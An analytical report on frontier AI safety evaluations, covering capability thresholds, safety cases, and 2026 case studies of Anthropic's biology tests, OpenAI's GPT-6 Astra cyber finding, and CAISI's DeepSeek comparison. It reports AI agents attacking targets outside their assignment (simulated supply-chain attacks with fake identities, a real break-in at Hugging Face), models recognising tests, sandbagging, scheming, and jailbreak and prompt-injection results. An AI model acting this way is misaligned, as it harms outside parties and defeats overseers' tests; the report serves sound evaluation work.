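A test-score threshold is a proxy for a capability threshold, which is less exact. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as capabilities at which a developer needs extra safety measures, and distinguishes them from risk thresholds, which concern the harm itself. OpenAI links test scores to capabilities through "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 10% on how well it states its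 risk tolerance in numbers, because its descriptions were vague and had no probabilities attached. If the capability threshold is vague, people can agree on a score and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### Safety margins

A model that is just below a dangerous level today may be above it in a few months, once users find better prompts and tools. Developers therefore leave a safety margin. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they choose a pass mark that shows a model is still some distance from the capability threshold. They measure this distance in months or in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods.

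A margin also allows for weak elicitation. Testers can reduce the guesswork by trying foreseeable improvements themselves, such as extra tools or further training on biology, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises.

Model M's rule-out threshold is only 5 points below the experts' average. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, better elicitation added about 16 points. To allow for a gain of 15 points, Model M's developer would have to lower the threshold from 50% to 40%, and the model would then need to score about 30% or less.

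### Two defaults for an undecided result

The developer can treat an undecided capability as present or as absent. Either choice may be wrong, but different people pay for the mistake.

| Default | If the model has the capability | If the model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as present | No mistake | The developer pays for unnecessary safeguards, and users put up with needless refusals and delays |
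| Treat it as absent | The public is exposed to a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | No mistake |

Suppose the safeguards cost C and would prevent harm worth H if the capability is real. Treating the capability as present is then cheaper on average whenever

probability that the capability is real > C / H

If the harm would be 50 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a 2% chance of harm is enough to justify them. For a pathogen capable of mass harm, the ratio is probably much higher than 50, and most of Model M's interval lies above the experts' average, so the developer should treat the capability as present.

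The default for undecided results also affects how carefully a developer tests. If the capability is presumed absent, a small, noisy test favours the developer, because a wide interval rarely lies entirely above the rule-in threshold. If it is presumed present, the developer has a reason to run a test large enough to rule out the capability in a safe model.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic used the cautious default in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The results for its two new models were mixed.

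| Test | Rule-out threshold | Rule-in threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a biological attack | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology tasks, set 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology tasks, set 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Expert testers' report | None | None | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |

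Opus 4's uplift was below the limit of 2.8 times, but Anthropic sensibly considered it too close to rule the capability out. People scored 63% on average with Opus 4 and 25% without it, each plus or minus 13 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, the interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.4 to 4.4 times, which includes the limit.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without determining that the model needed it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) gives two further reasons for acting early: to be ready before the safeguards became necessary, and to start improving them. The safeguards included filters that block help with biological weapons in real time, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic kept the option of returning to the weaker ASL-2 safeguards if further testing showed that the model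 didn't need ASL-3.

Anthropic did not apply the same default to Sonnet 4. Both of the model's virology scores were in the middle zone, and by the same calculation its uplift interval runs from about 0.95 to 3.0 times, which also crosses the limit. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold, partly because expert testers found it similar to the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. That conclusion may well have been right, but Anthropic reached it by weighing all the evidence, and a reader couldn't have predicted it from the published thresholds.

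### "Cannot rule out" and GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at this level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them
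- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August.

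On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. If the company had treated the capability as absent until then, it would have spent three and a half weeks developing a Critical model under weaker safeguards. This case shows that an undecided result can turn positive within weeks, though it doesn't show how often such suspicions prove correct.

### The structure of a safety case

A developer that can't rule out a capability may still be able to argue that its model is safe to release. A safety case sets out that argument and its supporting evidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and many other industries now use them. The conclusion has to be that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. Saying that the developer tested the system with the best available methods isn't enough, as Buhl,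 Sett and colleagues point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had added safety cases to its own process.

For misuse, a developer can argue that the model can't do the dangerous task, that safeguards prevent people from using it for that task, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Different rows of Model M's summary support each argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also considers arguments that a model would behave well even though it could cause a catastrophe, which matter more for harm a model might do by itself. A defeater is a reason a claim may be false despite the evidence for it.

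| Argument | Supporting rows | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | Capability score, control comparison | Weak elicitation; test tasks unlike the real ones |
| Safeguards prevent it | Refusal rate, adversarial result | A new jailbreak; attackers more skilled than the testers; theft of the model |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Control comparison and adversarial result, with estimates of how many people would try and how much harm they would do | More attempts than expected; no agreed limit on risk |

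**The model can't do it.** Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to build this argument for cyber attacks. They start with a broad claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break it down into claims that evidence can support:

1. The developer picks the easiest ways to cause serious harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
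2. It chooses test tasks that stand in for the real activity, here hacking challenges, and sets pass marks from how well non-experts and apprentices do on them without the model.
3. It runs the tests and argues that the results reflect the model's full ability, which means that the evaluators tried hard enough and the model didn't underperform on purpose.

Each step has its own defeaters. For instance, evaluators may prefer tasks that the model does badly on, and governments may keep some attack methods secret. The template also treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead, which would show how uncertainty accumulates across claims. A developer that is 95% sure of each of four independent claims should be only about 81% sure that all four are true.

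For Model M, the argument fails at the last step because the capability score doesn't rule out the capability, and the uplift trial's results are consistent with an increase of up to 24 points.

**Safeguards prevent misuse.** *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* is for developers who rely on safeguards to prevent misuse of their models. The case depends on claims that a success rate alone can't establish: that the testers' requests resemble those of real attackers, that the testers are more competent on average than the novices the developer is worried about, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The developer also has to keep testing after release and fix problems before the risk becomes too high. The example allows one month for a fix, so the developer must show that the risk will stay below its limit for at least a month even if the safeguards suddenly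 stop working.

Model M's developer can cite only 300 attempts, which are too few to rule out a 1% success rate. Its safety argument would depend heavily on banning attackers after a few attempts.

**The remaining risk is acceptable.** The same example compares the expected harm with and without the model and requires the increase to stay below a fixed limit. For Model M, the best guess for the combined uplift was 2.5 percentage points and the cautious estimate was 15. If ten people with basic scientific training tried each year, there would be 0.25 more successes a year under the best guess, or 1.5 under the cautious estimate, at a simulated task that is only part of a real attack. None of the four rows shows how many people would try or how many successes are acceptable.

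A numerical limit with a wide range and published assumptions seems better than a limit in words, which is much easier to reinterpret after the results are in. Critics can at least dispute the assumptions behind a number. Goemans and colleagues prefer words because they think a number would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve, and that is a fair description of the evidence.

### A safety case under review

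In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. To do so, the model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that it lacked them.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's safety case for scheming inability (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing such an explicit argument but found serious gaps. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", and it was unclear whether the company had used the case to make a decision or only as research.

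They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. An accident isn't sabotage, but a model with the same access could presumably make a similar change on purpose. (Their other example, a trading firm's loss of more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of the $1 billion that they themselves use to define severe harm.)

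The test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked these abilities in actual use. The safety case depends on the second claim. Model M's developer would have the same problem if its model had scored 30%, because it would still have to show that people who do badly on its questions can't make a pathogen.

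Some reasons to doubt a safety conclusion appear only once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff noticed while using a model built for long tasks. None of the existing pre-release tests had captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

### When experts disagree

Thresholds can't settle every case, because results often conflict. One expert might think Model M's capability score matters little, since most novices fail for lack of practical skill. Another might point to the uplift trial, in which more people succeeded with the model than without it. Both views are reasonable, and a report that gave only their average would leave out why the experts disagree.

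Barrett and colleagues had reviewers form their own judgements before discussing them, so that nobody just followed the group. They also tried to weigh each piece of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They published only verbal ratings, because the probabilities were too subjective and much of the evidence overlapped. Their most useful technique for recording dissent is probably the counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe, with its own evidence. In one, they argued that DeepMind had relied too much on human oversight, since people get tired, rushed and too trusting of automated systems.

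STREAM asks developers to report disagreements about how to interpret the results. It would also help readers to know if anyone overruled a recommendation, and who did. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

### Tests that can no longer rule anything out

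A rule-out test stops being useful once models do well on it. Claude Mythos 5.1 did far better than human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so its score can't support a claim that it lacks expert knowledge. The score also doesn't prove that the model could help someone make a virus.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws because it worried that Astra might have seen the ExploitBench answers in training. Astra did much better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI based its Critical finding on both the tests and the expert assessments.

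Developers will probably rely more on overall risk assessments as the easier tests run out. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, notes that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on such assessments. They can use more kinds of evidence, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer has followed its own rules.

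### Moving thresholds

Critics say that developers change their thresholds when models reach them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy had no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed the levels to describe safeguards rather than models.

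The charge is partly unfair, because the newer policy did specify the next capability thresholds and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against them before release. But Anthropic had originally promised to define the tests for the next level before it trained a model at the current level, and revising the policy later doesn't mean it kept that promise.

OpenAI also revised its rules in April 2025, reducing its capability levels to two and moving persuasion out of the framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the changes to lessons from its own testing and advice from outside experts. In August 2026, less than two weeks after the first Astra announcement, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules again. The timing looks suspicious, but the changes eWeek describes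 made security stricter.

Developers are right that early thresholds were partly guesses and that they should correct bad ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers' policies allow for updates as their understanding improves. The critics' case is strongest when a change makes a threshold less likely to be triggered and comes shortly before a model would have triggered the old one. Anthropic's change from 4.5 to 1.8 critical failures fits that description, even though the company's reasons were plausible. Developers could answer much of the criticism by reporting each new model's results under both the old and new thresholds.

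## Three published reports, from results to conclusion

Three reports from 2026 each draw one main conclusion from many results. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 lacks a dangerous biological capability, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra has a dangerous cyber capability. In May, CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about eight months behind the best American models.

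### Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of capability. CB-1 means that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. This level closely resembles the ASL-3 threshold for Opus 4. CB-2 means that a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

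Anthropic doesn't claim to have proved that Mythos 5.1 is a CB-1 model, but treats it as one because it is generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic already treats this way. The decision about CB-2 was harder.

| Test | Level | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.58 | Experts' average of 0.221 |
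| Getting DNA orders past screening | CB-1 | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |
| Designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | 75th percentile, then the best person |
| Predicting how RNA sequences perform | CB-2 | Above the 90th percentile of the same people | 75th percentile, then the best person |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Better than ESM-2, a specialised protein model | ESM-2's score |

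Several of the CB-1 scores come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot, because other versions tended to refuse. Anthropic ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final model. (The card's summary of findings states that all the evaluations used the final snapshot, which contradicts the description of the methods.)

The screening test is the only one on which Mythos 5.1 fell short of every benchmark, but Anthropic does not find the result very reassuring. The automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would never produce a working virus, so Anthropic plans to drop the test.

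OpenAI also ran the Virology Capabilities Test on Astra. The model scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as correct, which gives a cautious upper limit. SecureBio left refused questions out and got 57.8% for a pre-release version. On another biology test, with 60 questions about practical know-how, counting refusals and partial answers as correct raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, past OpenAI's threshold of 80%. OpenAI published both scores, so readers can see that the scoring method determines whether Astra crosses the threshold.

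The RNA test has an unusually good human baseline. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished sequences, each scored by an undisclosed laboratory measurement. The model must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology, and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, with a two-hour limit on its use of tools. One attempt beat the best human at prediction.

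Anthropic considers success on this test "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences. Failure would therefore have been good evidence against CB-2. Because Mythos 5.1 passed, Anthropic had to rely on people's judgement.

Experts worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert (a 3), and a third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic plots each rating separately, so readers can see the disagreement, but doesn't state in the card what ratings would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

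An exercise with Frontier Design produced the evidence that fits Anthropic's conclusion least well. Five biologists with PhDs, paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a fictional engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design and Anthropic both think the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. The CB-2 threshold is about replacing experts, so this result counts somewhat against Anthropic's conclusion.

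It is weak evidence, though, because there were only five teams. The specialists could occupy two of the five places in ten ways, so even if they had come first and second, the chance of that happening by luck would have been one in ten. There was also no control group working without the model. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but their opinion can't replace a control comparison. Finally, an ordinary specialist in plant disease is easier to replace than one of the world's leading weapons scientists.

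Anthropic decided against CB-2 because of four weaknesses that testers found. The model rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak questions and played down obstacles, sometimes misreported published findings, and presented guesses as firm estimates. Anthropic connects these weaknesses to its decision by stating that "these failure modes limit the model's effectiveness at serving as a substitute" for scarce experts.

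This is a reasonable argument, but other people could weigh the same weaknesses differently. Anthropic also suspects that the weaknesses are worse in the helpful-only version the testers used, so the final model may be more useful than they found. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence. It also gave Mythos 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, which should limit the damage if Anthropic's judgement is wrong.

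The biology section lists much the same kinds of safeguard as Anthropic used for Opus 4. It doesn't show how well they work, because it gives neither a refusal rate nor an attack success rate for biology. Anthropic calls the remaining CB-1 risk "low, but still not negligible" and refers readers to its August risk report for the reasons.

### OpenAI: Astra and cyber attacks

OpenAI had to decide whether Astra could attack well-defended systems without a person guiding it, which is roughly what the Critical level means. Two of its older hacking tests had become too easy for recent models, so OpenAI used four public benchmarks, two tests of its own, and experts.

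On ExploitBench, the model gets a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixed it. It has to turn the flaw into an attack. There are 41 flaws, and the grader checks for 16 signs of progress on each, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. OpenAI makes five attempts at each flaw and scores it as follows:

score = 100% if any attempt can run any code, otherwise ( different signs of progress across the attempts ) / 16

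The final score is the average over the 41 flaws. Like pass@k, this rule suits an attacker who can quickly tell which attempt worked.

Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, but its memory of the training data may have helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and used it to run its own code. OpenAI's newer test, which uses recently disclosed flaws, is less prone to this problem.

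OpenAI also corrected the grader for SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines. The public grader couldn't accurately identify which flaw an attack had used, which limited how high a model could score. OpenAI had another AI agent audit the attempts instead, and told the benchmark's maintainers. This is good practice, but it means Astra's score isn't comparable with the one in GPT-5.6 Sol's own card.

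Outside testing also found a large improvement. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra had an average success rate of 59% on a set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. With only ten scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval for the share solved runs from 60% to 98%. On shorter exercises, Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for Sol, but its evasion score was essentially unchanged at 52%.

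The most direct evidence came from the experts' tests on a browser and an operating system. One of Astra's attacks ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file, and another gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system. After describing these results, OpenAI writes that "our investigation has led us to conclude that Astra meets the critical threshold."

One of the two routes to Critical requires attacks on "many" well-defended systems. OpenAI describes successes against only a few, so it had to judge that Astra could do the same to many others. That judgement seems a sensible precaution. OpenAI's evidence is also stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. If the testers failed to draw out Astra's full abilities, the model is more dangerous than they found, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, whereas the same failure in Anthropic's biology tests would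 weaken Anthropic's.

Releasing a Critical model is safe only if its safeguards work. OpenAI tested Astra and earlier models without its production filters on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and gives a 95% confidence interval for each refusal rate. Astra refused more often than the earlier models, but OpenAI points out that the comparison favours Astra because automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training. This is a fair check on whether Astra resists only the kinds of attack used in its training, but it doesn't make the comparison with Sol fair.

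Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in material such as web pages could hijack a model working as an agent. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against a version of Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

A model with Astra's skills could also cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment. Their results rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders.

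| Test | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot | Substantial attack on a planted service outside the assignment | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI's simulation | Unrequested attack through outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI built its test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI took some of the hardest hacking problems from a benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked that system and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI ran this test without cyber safeguards and at maximum reasoning effort.

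AISI simulated difficult cyber evaluations in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models produced all the responses to Astra's actions, so it couldn't reach any real system. AISI tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target relies on. In some runs, Astra created fake identities, won the trust of an open-source project's developers with genuine contributions, and then tried to get malicious code accepted.

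On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% and 6.3%, counting only completed attacks. The article describes a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

According to OpenAI's card, AISI found this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Since 60 of 499 is 12.0%, the 29.2% must come from different runs or a different way of counting, and its denominator may not be 499. The gap between Astra and Sol is still unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 100 independent runs per model, the 95% intervals would be about 21% to 39% for Astra and 3% to 13% for Sol.

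The two counts in the card make a useful control comparison because the runs differed mainly in how clearly the instructions set the limits. Clearer instructions cut the attack rate from 12.0% to 0.4%. The 95% interval for the lower rate is about 0.1% to 1.4% if the runs were independent. An operator could prevent most of these attacks by stating the limits, but would probably still see some in thousands of similar runs.

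AISI checked Astra's written reasoning in a subset of runs where attacks were more likely. Astra had considered the scope of its task in all of them, so it hadn't simply overlooked the limits. It also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about its behaviour in real use. However, AISI notes that in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds.

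One such incident happened at AISI, where agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI was running seven models on two simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. OpenAI reports that Sol was responsible for two of the unsanctioned actions. Sol had internet access and no cyber filters, and nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. The situation simulated for Astra is therefore realistic, though Astra's behaviour in it may not be.

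It isn't clear why the two tests gave conflicting results. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the honeypot may resemble those tasks more than an open-source project does. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's counts in its card. But the card gives no matching figure for Sol, so a reader in early September could reasonably have thought Astra was better than Sol at staying within its limits in every such test.

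### CAISI: how far behind is DeepSeek V4 Pro?

CAISI examined only how capable DeepSeek V4 Pro is compared with the best American models. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The report has no refusal rates or adversarial results and doesn't conclude whether the model is safe. An earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models covered security and found shortcomings. Leaving out refusal rates is more defensible for a model that anyone can download, because users can train the refusals away.

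CAISI combines the results with the simple ability-and-difficulty model that Keller and colleagues used, then rescales capability so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. The last column below uses that rule to give each model's chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

| Model | Score, with 95% interval | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|
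| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag by finding the date when American models reached the same score. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so CAISI concludes that the model's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months".

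On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looks similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's table suggests why its answer differs from DeepSeek's. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of five benchmarks in science and mathematics, but lost on all four benchmarks in the other three fields.

| Benchmark | Field | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
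|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |

CAISI weights each field equally, so the three fields in which DeepSeek is behind outweigh the two in which it keeps up. In science and mathematics alone, DeepSeek shows little or no lag behind Opus 4.6.

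CAISI gives intervals for the scores but not for the lag. A rough calculation suggests that chance error in the scores has little effect on the lag. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the best American score rose by about 460 points in eight months, or 57 a month. A margin of 28 points then corresponds to about half a month, while the choice of benchmarks changed the lag by six months.

CAISI handled the choice of benchmarks well. It committed to the set in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of them use questions that aren't public, which makes it much harder for a developer to train for them. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The least reliable score is probably the one for hacking, which CAISI estimated from only some of the tasks.

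The measured lag depends on the tests. Britain's AISI later tested only cyber skills and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model, GLM-5.2, performed like the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. That lag is shorter than the overall lag CAISI found, even though cyber skills are one of DeepSeek's weaker areas in CAISI's table.

CAISI also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, chosen because it was the only American model close enough in both performance and price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

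### Later changes, and the reports side by side

OpenAI updated the Astra card on three dates in September, and none of the changes it lists affects the Critical finding. On September 9, it added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model will be reliable in other settings, which is consistent with the disagreement between OpenAI's honeypot and AISI's simulation. On September 22, it added results for Astra on new versions of some alignment tests, so two people could quote different scores from the same card.

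Both developers have since published cards for newer models, GPT-6.2 and Mythos 5.2. These cards don't change the conclusions about the older models. In biology, the Mythos 5.2 card still relied partly on experts' estimates instead of a control group.

| | Anthropic on biology | OpenAI on cyber | CAISI on overall capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is measured** | Virology knowledge, biological design, and experts' ratings of the model's help | Success at building attacks, refusals under attack, and attacks outside the assignment | Success on nine benchmarks in five fields |
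| **What carries an interval** | The virology and DNA screening scores, but not the experts' ratings | Refusal rates on fixed jailbreak prompts, but not the lists of successful expert-led attacks | Each model's overall score, but not the lag in months |
| **What is compared with what** | Mythos 5.1 with earlier Claude models, human experts and a specialised protein model | Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and with the definition of Critical | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, by release date |
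| **Where judgement takes over** | Deciding that the model's weaknesses keep it from replacing rare experts | Deciding that attacks on a few well-defended systems show it could attack many | Choosing the benchmarks and giving the five fields equal weight |

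## What a report can and cannot certify

Suppose a regulator asks Model M's developer to certify that the model is safe. Certifying a claim means vouching, on stated evidence and with a stated chance of error, that it holds in actual use. The developer's results don't support certifying that Model M is safe, but they support some narrower claims.

### What test results can establish

One verified success is enough to show that a model has a capability, as long as it wasn't a lucky guess or an answer the model looked up. Once Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser, OpenAI didn't need a confidence interval to conclude that it could. But a single success doesn't show how often the model would succeed or how it would do against other targets.

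A report can establish that one model does better than another under stated conditions. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered more of the 1,829 known vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5 did, and with a sample that large, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The result might be different with other tools or with unpublished vulnerabilities.

Failing an easy test is informative too. If Model M, with its safeguards off and after serious elicitation, couldn't answer questions that most biology students can, it would be hard to believe that the model could guide a novice through making a virus. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, though, because models sometimes fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at harder ones.

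Finally, a report can establish that a safeguard withstood a specific set of attempts to break it. Model M's safeguards withstood 300 attempts, which by the rule of three puts the success rate for attempts of that kind below about 1%. The developer can't claim the same bound for other kinds of attempts.

### Why safety is harder to certify

These claims all concern what happened in a test, or would happen in one much like it. A claim that Model M is safe also covers situations nobody has tested. Evaluators have to choose which dangers to look for, and they will miss those they haven't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people overlook. Evaluators can also leave out a danger they know about. As thezvi points out in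 *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 didn't count cyber attacks among its core threats, even though its models had recently broken into real systems.

Even when evaluators test for a danger, they may not get the model's best performance. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of software flaw) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With better software tools from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

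Test tasks also differ from real ones, so a score that predicts how a model will do on similar questions may not predict how much it would help an attacker. Real tasks may be harder for the model to help with, as the Boston laboratory trial suggests. They may also be easier, because people outside a test can take as long as they like and try approaches that the evaluators ruled out or never considered.

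Even an accurate report can go out of date. Developers update their models, users build better tools, and attackers find new jailbreaks. A system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Behaviour might also change without an update. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misalignment could spread between copies of a model while it is in use, for example through notes that one copy leaves and others read. Meta's safety report on Muse Spark doesn't mention this possibility. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview analyses it, but the later sections, including the overall risk assessment, don't refer to the analysis.

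The most awkward obstacle is that a model may recognise a test. If it behaves well only when it detects signs of one, it will look safer than it is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use since the previous edition in January 2025.

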